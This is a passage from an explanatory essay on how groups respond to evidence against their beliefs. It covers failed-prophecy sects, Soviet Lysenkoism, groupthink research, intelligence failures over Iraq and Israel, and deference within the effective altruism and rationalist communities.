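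Riecken wrote in his notes that he had "precipitated what seems to have been quite a scene" in the house. Kelly treats this as an admission that Riecken caused the study's climactic events, but the quote seems to refer only to the upset after he walked out. Still, both the speech that best illustrates the theory and the message that explained the prophecy's failure came immediately after something Riecken said or did. Martin had already offered one explanation before he intervened, so she might have found another without him.

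Other observers gave the group false evidence. One of them, Liz Williams, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin told people that Williams and another observer had arrived mysteriously, and the researchers noted that she took the two observers' stories as "independent confirmation of the whole business". According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group's members.

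Kelly's evidence is strong on recruiting, because talking to reporters isn't much of an increase for a group that was already working hard to win converts. His evidence about belief is weaker. *When Prophecy Fails* gives most of the ordinary members pseudonyms, which makes their later beliefs hard to trace. Some of what Kelly calls backtracking could also be reinterpretation. Charles Laughead, for example, told a magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds like an attempt to rescue the prophecy.

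### Whether the theory needs this case

Some scholars think the wider theory holds even if Kelly is right about the book. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the study raised ethical problems, but that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow. He said Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers this point in his paper, arguing that Festinger and his colleagues did not expect disappointed Christian sects to give up Christianity, only the sect's own claims, so by their standard a general belief in aliens doesn't count as holding on to the prophecy.

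*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) objected that scholars judged the whole study by whether believers recruit after a failure. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Cindy Harmon-Jones and her co-author argue that the theory never implied that belief always intensifies or stays intense forever. They also point to thousands of later experiments, including one in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then expressed stronger belief in his divinity.

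One well-known kind of dissonance experiment replicated only partly when many laboratories repeated it in 2024. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the opinion in the essay, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that they move further when they feel free to refuse, but the replication did not find this. The theory's defenders reply that even the students who were meant to feel they had little choice felt fairly free.

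These experiments are a better basis for the general theory than the study of Martin's group. But they can't show what a community does in the months after a failed prophecy, when members can leave, argue with each other or wait for their leader to explain. Learning that requires studies of other groups, preferably ones that meet the five conditions.

### A sect that set twenty dates

*When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) describes a group that met all five conditions. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i Faith, which disowns it. He announced that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980, and wrote that any religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. His followers built shelters, some ran up large debts, and about 150 people in four states planned to go underground. The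 researchers, who had told Jensen about their study, waited with believers in three of the shelters.

Nothing happened at 5:55, and people hardly mentioned it. A large group from one shelter went to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence. Jensen moved the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May. He compared himself to Noah, who, according to Baha'i teaching, had also predicted his flood too early. He claimed to have fulfilled a prophecy in the Book of Revelation, because newspapers had carried his message around the world.

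About 80 people attended the sect's feast on the night before the predicted war, though some were friends and relatives who had never been committed. Attendance fell to 36 at the next feast, on 16 May, and to 11 by late September. Recruiting, which had been central to the sect, almost stopped. Jensen brought a box of his books to the May feast and told his followers to "Teach as you never have before!", but nobody took a copy.

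Balch and colleagues saw no sign of enthusiasm at the meetings, even though nearly all of the 36 were core members and the loss of less committed members should have made the meetings more fervent. The committed members were demoralised too, and some took months to admit to the researchers how badly the failure had shaken them. Others who had seemed to be true believers now said they had always been sceptical.

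Six months later, the researchers could find only four people in Missoula who no longer believed Jensen was the figure promised in scripture. In the other three states, nearly everyone had rejected him. This fits the 1956 claim that believers need one another's support, but members in those states were also far from Jensen himself, and the researchers interviewed only eight of them.

*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, a later study by Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), covers 20 predicted dates in the sect's history between 1980 and 1995. Jensen set the first, for the nuclear war, and another in 1986, when he expected Halley's comet to break up and bombard the earth. His follower Neal Chase set the other 18 in the 1990s with Jensen's approval. Most of them were for smaller disasters that would lead up to the end, such as a nuclear bomb in New York.

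The two leaders behaved much as the 1956 book would predict. After a prophecy failed, they sent out press releases, gave interviews and urged members to recruit, although the earlier study describes Jensen's efforts in 1980 as subdued. They explained the failures in seven ways, including that the event had happened spiritually, that God had granted a reprieve, and that they had got the date wrong. Chase had predicted the bombing of New York for November 1992. When terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center three months later, he used a biblical phrase about "a season and a time" to explain the delay. In 1994 he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

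Ordinary members, by contrast, talked eagerly about the comet before it was due but made hardly any preparations. Some were already suggesting that the prediction might be a test of faith or that Jensen could be mistaken, excuses they had used to explain the failure in 1980. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still gave the predictions much weight. Another said that the group had become "immune" and that most people would be shocked if a prediction came true.

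Most members had, in a sense, corrected the mistake by no longer spending money on shelters or rearranging their lives around the dates. But the sect never admitted that its method of prediction didn't work, and its leaders went on using it. One of Jensen's staunchest supporters told prospective members to ignore Chase's predictions, and said that people would have preferred Chase to stop. Because the failed predictions now did little to disrupt members' lives, there was less pressure on anyone to confront him.

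In 1994 the sect had 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere. More people were leaving by then, mostly because of quarrels over doctrine and a new governing council that interfered in members' private lives. The researchers found no sign that people were leaving because the prophecies had failed.

### Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses

In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to replicate the 1956 study, using a Pentecostal group whose leader, "Mrs. Shepard", seemed to have foretold a nuclear attack. Balch and colleagues recount that 135 members entered shelters and 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until Shepard told them to come out. They said their faith was as firm as ever, and decided that God had been testing them and using them to warn a complacent world. But they made no effort to recruit, even though reporters and visitors gave them plenty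 of chances.

Hardyck and Braden suggested that the Pentecostals had less need of converts because they already gave each other strong support and had faced less ridicule from outsiders than Martin's followers had. Balch and his co-authors think the first days after the failure matter more. Mrs. Shepard's followers were together, in shelters linked by intercom, and faced the press as a group when they came out. Martin's followers were in one house and heard her explanation within hours. Jensen's were scattered among several shelters and their own homes, and did not meet again for more than two weeks. People who have to explain themselves to reporters in front of their friends are likely to act like believers, whatever they privately think.

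The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event. In Montana, members' memories often didn't match what the researchers had seen them do. The 32 Pentecostals who left the shelters early may also have had the most doubts.

Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end of the world several times, looked at recruiting over longer periods. According to Kelly, Joseph Zygmunt found in a 1970 review that the Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions. Richard Singelenberg, who studied Dutch Witnesses after a failed prophecy for 1975, also concluded in 1989 that such failures hurt recruitment. The Witnesses still survived, so a group can outlast a fall in recruiting.

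The three groups that researchers studied at close range compare as follows:

| | Did the group survive? | Did belief survive? | Did recruiting rise? | Did they reinterpret the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's group, 1954 | No | In aliens, but probably not in the prophecy | Probably not | Yes, within hours |
| Mrs. Shepard's Pentecostals | Yes, at least for some weeks | Members said so | No | Yes |
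| Jensen's sect, 1980 | Yes, with far fewer active members | Mostly in Missoula, mostly not elsewhere | No, it nearly stopped | Yes, repeatedly |

Reinterpretation is the only outcome common to all three. It is also the easiest, because it requires only one person with an idea, while recruiting takes time and exposes people to ridicule.

### How often groups survive

Melton (1985) argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that for believers "prophecy seldom fails". The prediction is only one part of a religious group's life, alongside its other beliefs, rituals and friendships. When the predicted day passes, members comfort each other and usually conclude that the event took place unseen, on a spiritual level. He thought such trials tend to strengthen religious groups.

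His best-known example is the Millerites, about 50,000 Americans whom the preacher William Miller had led to expect Christ's return. The last date they expected it, in October 1844, passed without it, and Miller admitted his mistake. But Hiram Edson, one of his followers in New York State, decided that on that day Christ had entered the innermost part of a temple in heaven instead of coming to earth. The people who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists.

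Melton also describes the followers of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, at 64, that she would give birth to a divine child. She died without doing so. One disciple, George Turner, explained that the child had gone straight to heaven, but then predicted its return in 1820 and lost his credibility when it did not appear. The followers turned to John Wroe, who said the child would return after an indefinite period of testing. A group that survives by reinterpreting its prophecy may therefore end up with a belief no event can disprove, which makes it harder for the group to correct itself again.

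In 1999 Lorne Dawson reviewed the research and also concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Aphelis' *If six o'clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes* quotes him as saying that the reasons are "much more complicated" than the 1956 book implies.

In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that a failed prophecy most often ends the group. He says that Melton and Dawson were misled by survivorship bias, which arises when the cases that survive are easier to find than the ones that don't. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world, 70 of them break up and 30 carry on. Years later, scholars find good records of 27 of the 30 survivors, which have members, buildings and archives, but of only 7 of the 70 that broke up. Of the 34 groups they know about, 27, or 79 percent, survived, although only 30 percent of the original 100 did.

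Kelly adds that the published cases don't support the optimistic view even if one ignores this bias. He writes in his paper on the 1956 book that two of the five groups Melton counts as survivors fell apart at once, another lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of a fourth. Dawson's survivors include a Canadian group that his own source describes as defunct. Melton and Dawson also both count Martin's group as a survivor.

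Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by choosing groups before the predicted date, as the teams that studied Martin and Jensen did. One of those groups broke up and the other survived, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often such groups survive. The two groups may also be unusual, because both teams found them through press coverage.

Kelly's conclusion also calls for caution, for two reasons. First, small groups often break up without a failed prophecy, and Kelly cites a historian who found that some local flying saucer clubs lasted only a few months. To show that failed prophecies cause groups to break up, researchers would need to compare groups whose prophecies failed with similar groups that made no prediction, as Azoulay and his colleagues compared the subfields of scientists who had died with those of living scientists. Second, counting groups gives Martin's few dozen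 followers the same weight as 50,000 Millerites. Even if most groups broke up, most people who had believed a failed prophecy could have stayed in groups that survived.

Kelly reports that groups do better after a failed prophecy if they had based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's personal revelations. The Adventists could reinterpret scripture. Jensen's followers told the researchers that they had neglected the basic Baha'i teachings, and they turned their attention to those. Martin's followers had only her messages, so they had less to fall back on when those proved wrong.

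### Why the original account lasted

Scholars had evidence against the recruiting claim almost from the start. Hardyck and Braden's replication failed in 1962 and Balch's in 1983. In 1985, Melton wrote that the claim should be discarded until someone observed it again. But as late as 2001, Dein wrote in *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails* that Festinger's theory had been the standard way of understanding failed prophecy "until fairly recently". Citation patterns also change slowly after failed replications in other parts of psychology.

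A comment on the forum LessWrong, *debunking when prophecy fails*, suggests that if Kelly is right, the psychologists illustrate their theory better than Martin did, because when their prediction failed, they explained the failure away and won converts to the theory. But ordinary ambition would explain their behaviour just as well.

The failed replications showed that other groups behaved differently, but a reader could still believe the original story by concluding that Martin's group was a special case. Melton did so, attributing the group's behaviour to her personality and the attention of the local press. Finding out whether the account was true required checking it against other records of the same group. Festinger's notes were sealed, but the UFO magazines were available, and Martin and the Laugheads were public figures in the UFO world for years. Kelly remarks that a postcard to any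 of them might have settled the matter decades ago.

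## Official histories: Soviet genetics and two intelligence failures

Governments keep far better records than Dorothy Martin's followers did. Historians can read a dictatorship's letters and minutes once its archives open, and a public inquiry can demand documents and question the people who wrote them. These investigators can often establish who doubted an official view, whom the doubters told and how their superiors responded. But they usually know which doubts were justified by the time they look this closely.

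### Lysenko and the ban on genetics

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who became famous around 1930 for vernalization, a method of chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed that it would greatly increase harvests and that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Geneticists already knew the second claim was false. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), four specialists called the method promising in 1929 but advised thorough testing. The government ignored the advice and ordered farms to adopt it in 1931. By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took an unrealistic amount of labour and could do harm, because fewer of the chilled seeds germinated.

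Anyone with a field could check this claim, unlike the doctrines that worry Joshi. But officials badly needed good news. About 6 million people had died in the famine of 1932–33, after Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms. Geneticists said they could produce new crop varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. When his methods failed, he blamed enemies and made new promises.

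Disagreeing with Lysenko became dangerous. During the purges of 1936 to 1938, the authorities shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and Lysenko became its president. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, had helped Lysenko early on at the government's request. In 1939 Lysenko and an ally denounced him to the prime minister. Police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Even so, biologists kept teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko until 1948.

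A meeting of the agricultural academy in Moscow that summer stopped them. Lysenko had written to Stalin for support, and Stalin replied that Lysenko's school of biology was the only scientific one. Stalin also reviewed Lysenko's speech in advance. About 700 people attended, and only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his speech. Three of the eight immediately recanted, and four more did so later. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him.

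Ministries then closed genetics departments and laboratories. In the autumn of 1948 alone, 127 teachers lost their jobs, 66 of them professors. Several thousand people were eventually dismissed, demoted or removed from senior posts. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in their experiments.

### Why this was mostly silence

The seven scientists who recanted had learned that the Party had made up its mind, but they had heard no new evidence about heredity. Pavel Lukyanenko, who had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, told the meeting that his work followed Lysenko's school. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who was president of the national Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." His compromise allowed him to handle the dismissals at his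 academy himself, and fewer people lost their jobs there than in the universities.

Kuran's model of preference falsification predicts that people will voice doubts they hid out of fear once the danger lessens. Stalin died in 1953, and in 1955 more than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Some signatories may have changed their minds only after the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953, which made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. But many biologists had made the same criticisms before the 1948 meeting.

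The signatories only partly succeeded. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but became an adviser to Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev. A few geneticists found shelter in laboratories that physicists set up inside their own institutes. Genetics returned fully to schools and universities only after the Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Lysenko lost his post as director of the Institute of Genetics in 1965. That same year, however, the man who had chaired the 1948 meeting became president of the agricultural academy, a post he held for 13 years. Criticising Lysenko remained risky until the mid-1980s.

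Fear does not explain everyone's behaviour. Stalin himself believed that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired, and some of Lysenko's followers probably did too. Others gained by taking over the jobs of the people they denounced. The record can't show how many speakers at the 1948 meeting were sincere, ambitious or afraid.

Other countries offer a rough comparison. In Japan, where the state didn't punish geneticists, some scientists took Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s, partly because they didn't know what had really happened at the meeting. In Britain and the United States most biologists rejected them, although a few communists hesitated. So persuasion could win Lysenko some supporters, but Borinskaya and colleagues describe no country where his school took over biology without state help.

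People in 1948 could see that chilled seeds germinated badly without knowing what a gene was made of. Lysenko had also promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare, when ordinary yields were 700 to 800.

### Groupthink

The American psychologist Irving Janis studied bad decisions by people who had much less to fear. In 1972 he published an analysis of four blunders by presidents or commanders and their advisers: the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added a further failure, the Watergate cover-up. He concluded that members of cohesive groups can care so much about agreeing that they stop examining their plans critically, and he called this groupthink.

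By 1982 Janis had listed seven conditions that make groupthink more likely. The group's members are close, think alike, and are cut off from outsiders. Their leader pushes a preferred option, and they have no methodical way of making decisions. They are under stress from an outside threat, and their self-esteem is low, perhaps after a recent failure.

He also listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and assume they are morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and pressure anyone who dissents. Some become what Janis called "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

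His remedies were mostly changes to how meetings work. He advised leaders to keep their own preference to themselves at first and to ask every member to raise doubts. They could give the same question to separate groups, bring in outside experts and appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Before a final decision, the group should meet once more to hear any remaining doubts.

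Janis deliberately chose a name that sounded like Orwell's "doublethink", and the idea became very popular. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reports more than 700 citations of his work in three and a half years. But when Esser reviewed the evidence in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), he could discuss only 11 laboratory studies and a few dozen historical cases that researchers had analysed with varying care.

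Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues' *Assessing political group dynamics* (1992) is the most thorough test of the historical cases. It uses published histories of ten decisions to describe how each group worked, in terms of a standard set of statements, and compares each description with an ideal case of groupthink and with other patterns of good and bad decision-making. According to Esser, the results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. The study also classified the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not two American rescue missions that Janis had suspected of it.

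The results were less favourable to his explanation. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted that members would press for agreement, but closeness and stress hardly mattered. Clark McCauley had found much the same in 1989. All the decisions he examined came from close groups, including the good ones, so closeness couldn't explain the difference. Esser's review of both kinds of research gives roughly this picture:

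| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Members are close | Little or no link | Little or no link, sometimes the opposite |
| Leader pushes a preferred option | Among the best predictors | Mostly supports Janis |
| No methodical procedure | Strong link when combined with related faults | Three of four studies support Janis |
| Members are cut off from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, with mixed results |
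| Members think alike | Among the best predictors | Too few tests |
| Stress from a threat | Little or no link | Some support from a few studies |

In three of the experiments, members of close groups held back their doubts less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. Another result was that groups with a forceful leader tended to accept the leader's solution, although their members privately agreed with it less. McCauley thought something similar had happened over the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, where some advisers went along with plans they didn't believe in. In the other four cases he classed as groupthink, he thought the members had convinced themselves. A secret ballot might have exposed the doubts in the first two cases but would not have helped in the other four.

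The historical tests share a weakness because historians know how a decision turned out before they describe the meeting. If they dwell on the silences before a disaster and the lively debate before a success, researchers who rely on their books will tend to agree with Janis, even if the meetings were similar. The experiments avoid this problem, and they support his claims about leaders and procedures but not his claim about closeness. The claims about leaders and procedures therefore deserve the most confidence. A founder who announces the answer at the start of a meeting is probably a greater danger to a community of shared belief than warm friendships among its members.

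### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators then found no biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

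The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) blames a "group think" dynamic, among other failures, and cites Janis. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks and did not send it to outside reviewers. One senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

One fault the committee found was "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another and leave out the doubts about the earlier one. Analysts thought the presence of a certain tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From this they concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and had stockpiled up to 500 tonnes, much of it in the previous year.

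If the analysts were 70 percent confident in each of these three steps, assuming the one before it was right, the conclusion would be only about 34 percent likely unless something else supported it. But if each assessment treated the previous one as settled, a reader who saw only the last step would think the conclusion was 70 percent likely.

### Curveball

The claims about biological weapons rested mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile laboratories. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service that would not let the Americans question him. The Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of an inquiry that President George W. Bush ordered, traces how his story spread.

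Between January 2000 and September 2001, a Pentagon intelligence service passed on almost 100 reports from an Iraqi source code-named Curveball. It didn't try to find out whether he was reliable, because its officials thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether his account was technically plausible, but they couldn't question him or his interrogators.

The estimate attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to several sources. Three other people had reported something similar, but each had provided only one report. One took back his account after the invasion. American officials had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. The commission also notes that frequent intelligence reports can seem to confirm one another even when they all come from the same source. This is double counting,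 and secrecy also kept many readers from discovering where the reports came from.

Several people had doubts about Curveball. An American officer who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he didn't speak it. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite pictures showed a wall across a route that he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. A senior CIA officer said that in the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service handling Curveball told him over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. The officer passed this on but didn't think it very important, because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

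In December a CIA manager argued heatedly with an analyst who defended Curveball, and the analyst seems to have won. Nobody told Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, about these doubts before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

### Finding nothing

Analysts also treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things. A CIA memorandum stated that UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden".

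Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that the laboratories exist, and thinks that any one search has only a 10 percent chance of finding them. One failed search should lower her confidence to 78 percent, and ten should lower it to 58 percent if the searches are independent. However well Iraq hides things, a failed search can never be a reason to become more confident that the laboratories exist.

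The same presumption affected whom the agencies believed. The Senate committee found that analysts and intelligence collectors assumed that people who denied that weapons programmes existed were lying or ignorant, while they valued those who confirmed it. Jill similarly judged Ian's results by whether he agreed with her.

### How well groupthink explains the error

Janis wrote about small groups of advisers who met face to face. The people who worked on Iraq belonged to many agencies and sometimes disagreed openly. For example, the Air Force said in a footnote to the estimate that it doubted Iraq's small drones were mainly for spreading biological agents. Most of the committee's examples of groupthink show analysts misreading evidence in the same way, and few show anyone suppressing a doubt to fit in.

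A shared experience may explain more. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and they were determined not to be fooled again. The analysts' errors had a common cause, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, whether or not they wanted to please one another. The mistake of 2002 was also partly an overcorrection for the earlier one.

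Political pressure is another possible explanation, because the Bush administration was preparing for war. Both inquiries found no evidence that pressure had changed the estimate, and the analysts told the commission that it never had. But analysts would have been reluctant to admit this, and some may have leaned towards the expected answer without noticing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggests undue influence, but does not prove it. The case for pressure is weaker for biological weapons, because analysts started to raise those estimates in 2000, when Curveball's first reports arrived and Bush had not yet taken office.

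Deception and ordinary uncertainty also played a part. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before 1991 and lied to inspectors afterwards. According to the commission, only a handful of people close to Saddam Hussein knew about some of his decisions to abandon the programmes. Other countries' intelligence services made the same mistake.

Both inquiries tried to allow for hindsight. The Senate committee's staff, many of them former analysts, tried to ignore the postwar findings until they had finished reviewing the earlier evidence. The commission described hindsight as an occupational hazard. It accepted that the agencies could reasonably suspect Iraq of having kept some weapons, but blamed them for letting that suspicion harden into a presumption and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. That seems fair, because analysts could have seen in 2002 that their evidence supported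 saying Iraq might have these weapons, but not that it had them.

### Israel in 1973

After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, American officials worked on their own devil's advocacy programme, which Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, describes as largely unknown today. But decades later, the Senate committee found no sign that anyone had used devil's advocates or similar methods to question whether Iraq had weapons programmes. It concluded that the presumption that Iraq had them was so strong that nobody saw a need for such methods.

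Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This assumption became known as "the conception". On 5 October 1973, the day before the war, military intelligence circulated a report that listed many signs that both countries had finished preparing to attack, but still concluded that war was unlikely. Five of the six senior analysts who worked on Egypt and Syria thought that war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who received the report didn't know this.

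In findings published in 1974, a state commission blamed flawed analysis for much of the failure and recommended removing the head of military intelligence and some of his senior staff. The military also created a unit to argue against prevailing assessments, later known by an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Such a unit is meant to make both analysts and decision-makers doubt the accepted view, sometimes by putting forward an artificial case, according to a summary of Eyal Pascovich's research quoted in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*.

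### Israel before October 2023

The unit still existed when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. The military published the results of its own investigations in February 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigations found that officers had been so sure Hamas was too afraid to invade that they dismissed contrary information or reinterpreted it to fit that belief.

Some intelligence staff had noticed the danger and reported it. Lawfare describes a report by Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, about a Hamas exercise to practise capturing a mock Israeli base. The report warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, and in October Hamas took 251. A sergeant in the unit wrote to senior officers that the attack was "no longer a plan only on paper". One lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me", according to the Institute for Defense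 Analyses. In July 2022 a general had ordered preparations for a war based on a captured Hamas plan, but Ynetnews reports that nobody acted on the order.

In a letter that December, the head of the devil's advocate unit also said he had warned four times between 21 and 27 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, twice in written notes to senior military and political leaders. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* bases this account on a television report about the letter. He wrote the letter after the attack and had an obvious interest in showing that he had done his job. But he gave dates and said the warnings were widely distributed, so an inquiry could easily check his claims.

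His warnings may have been less specific than they now seem. He reportedly argued that Hamas had reasons to want a confrontation soon, especially progress towards an agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia. A reader could have accepted that argument and still expected rocket attacks rather than an invasion. According to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence sources thought the main failure was not considering that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion.

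A devil's advocate is also easy to ignore because disagreeing is the job. Suppose a general thinks there is a 5 percent chance of an attack this month. He expects the advocate to warn him 90 percent of the time if an attack is coming and 80 percent of the time if none is. A warning should raise his estimate only to 5.6 percent. If an ordinary analyst would warn him 60 percent of the time before an attack and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the same warning from her should raise it to 24 percent. To have much effect, the advocate must either give reasons the general can judge for himself or stay quiet when there is little to say. Experiments have compared assigned critics with people who really disagree.

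### Deception, false alarms and hindsight

Hamas also worked hard to mislead Israel. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports the military's finding that the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, thought success depended on total surprise. This explanation is compatible with the one about Israeli assumptions, because it is much easier for an enemy to feign fear when its target already believes it is afraid.

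Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials noticed several signs that night but explained them away. They decided not to tell troops, partly because a visible change in the troops' behaviour might have shown Hamas how Israel was watching it. The need for secrecy gave them a reason to keep quiet even if they had some doubts.

Such signs look much clearer after an attack. Suppose similar ones always appear before an attack but also appear on 1 ordinary night in 50, and that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 5,000. When they appear, the chance of an attack that night is still only about 1 percent, so an officer who thought that nothing would happen would be right about 99 times out of 100. But a 1 percent chance of a massacre can justify waking the troops on the border, especially if the alternative is to rely on a belief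 that the enemy won't attack. It is fairer to criticise the officers for taking too few precautions than for failing to predict the attack.

In *50 years and one day* (2026), the analyst Michael Milshtein argues that the failures of 1973 returned in 2023, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy and too much faith in technology. The resemblance is striking, but comparing two disasters doesn't show that these habits caused them. He would also need to examine the years between, when the same habits may have been common and no surprise attack followed.

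An independent inquiry could settle some of this, but by October 2026 Israel still had no state commission on the attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had repeatedly called for an investigation but had not set one up. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that politicians were still arguing about who should appoint the commission's members. Netanyahu wanted the governing coalition and the opposition to be represented on it. Israelis have therefore had to rely largely on the military's investigations of itself, on leaks and on journalism. The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7* reports that conspiracy theories have spread in the absence of an independent account.

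## Self-study and criticism in the effective altruism and rationalist communities

Effective altruists and rationalists have spent years publicly discussing how their own communities might go wrong, often before any problem had occurred, whereas Israel's military investigated itself after a disaster.

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can. They support causes such as preventing malaria, improving the lives of farm animals and reducing the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Many of them also belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around a series of blog posts on clear thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote the essay comparing groups to a cooling gas.

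Members debate their own deference on public forums, so outsiders can follow the argument unusually closely. But nearly all the evidence is testimony about what people have noticed in themselves and their friends. The few measurements come mostly from surveys answered by volunteers, which record whom members say they trust and how satisfied they are, but not whether their beliefs are right.

### Borrowed beliefs

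An employee might put up a fire alarm because her boss told her to, or because she thinks her boss knows more about fires than she does. *Deferring*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the first deferring to authority and the second epistemic deferring. People easily confuse the two because bosses often do know more. Suppose a charity tells its staff to plan as if a pandemic will start within ten years. After months of planning this way, some of them may come to believe that one will, although nobody has given them evidence for it.

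Status also makes it harder to tell independent views from borrowed ones. A senior person may think well of a junior colleague who independently reaches the same view as she does, which gives the colleague a reason to present a borrowed view as his own.

Beliefs copied from other people are also hard to update. Suppose Nadia works out that bed nets are the best use of her donation, because they are cheap and prevent many deaths from malaria. Her friend Tom adopts her conclusion without learning how she reached it. Then a study finds that mosquitoes in one country have become resistant to the insecticide on the nets. Nadia can redo her estimate, but Tom can't tell whether the study matters. He has to wait for Nadia to do so, and anyone who copied Tom has to wait even longer.

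When many people take their views from the same person, they also share that person's mistakes. *The problem of graceful deference*, a post from November 2025, gives an example from its author's career. If someone had asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would have given a technical argument that it could help make AI safe. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He thinks that people worried about AI put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous systems, partly because so many of them followed Yudkowsky's lead. Their technical arguments would have hidden how much of their agreement came from following him.

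Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the same forum, replied that people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have first studied such questions themselves. He also said that Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had posted objections to them. If so, the community had the criticism in writing, but too few people acted on it. The discussion ended when the author banned Wei Dai from commenting on his posts, because he thought Wei Dai kept attacking a position the author didn't hold. Wei Dai agreed that he had partly misunderstood, and the author later withdrew his harshest description of him. The ban may have been reasonable, but it excluded from those discussions someone who said he had objected at the time.

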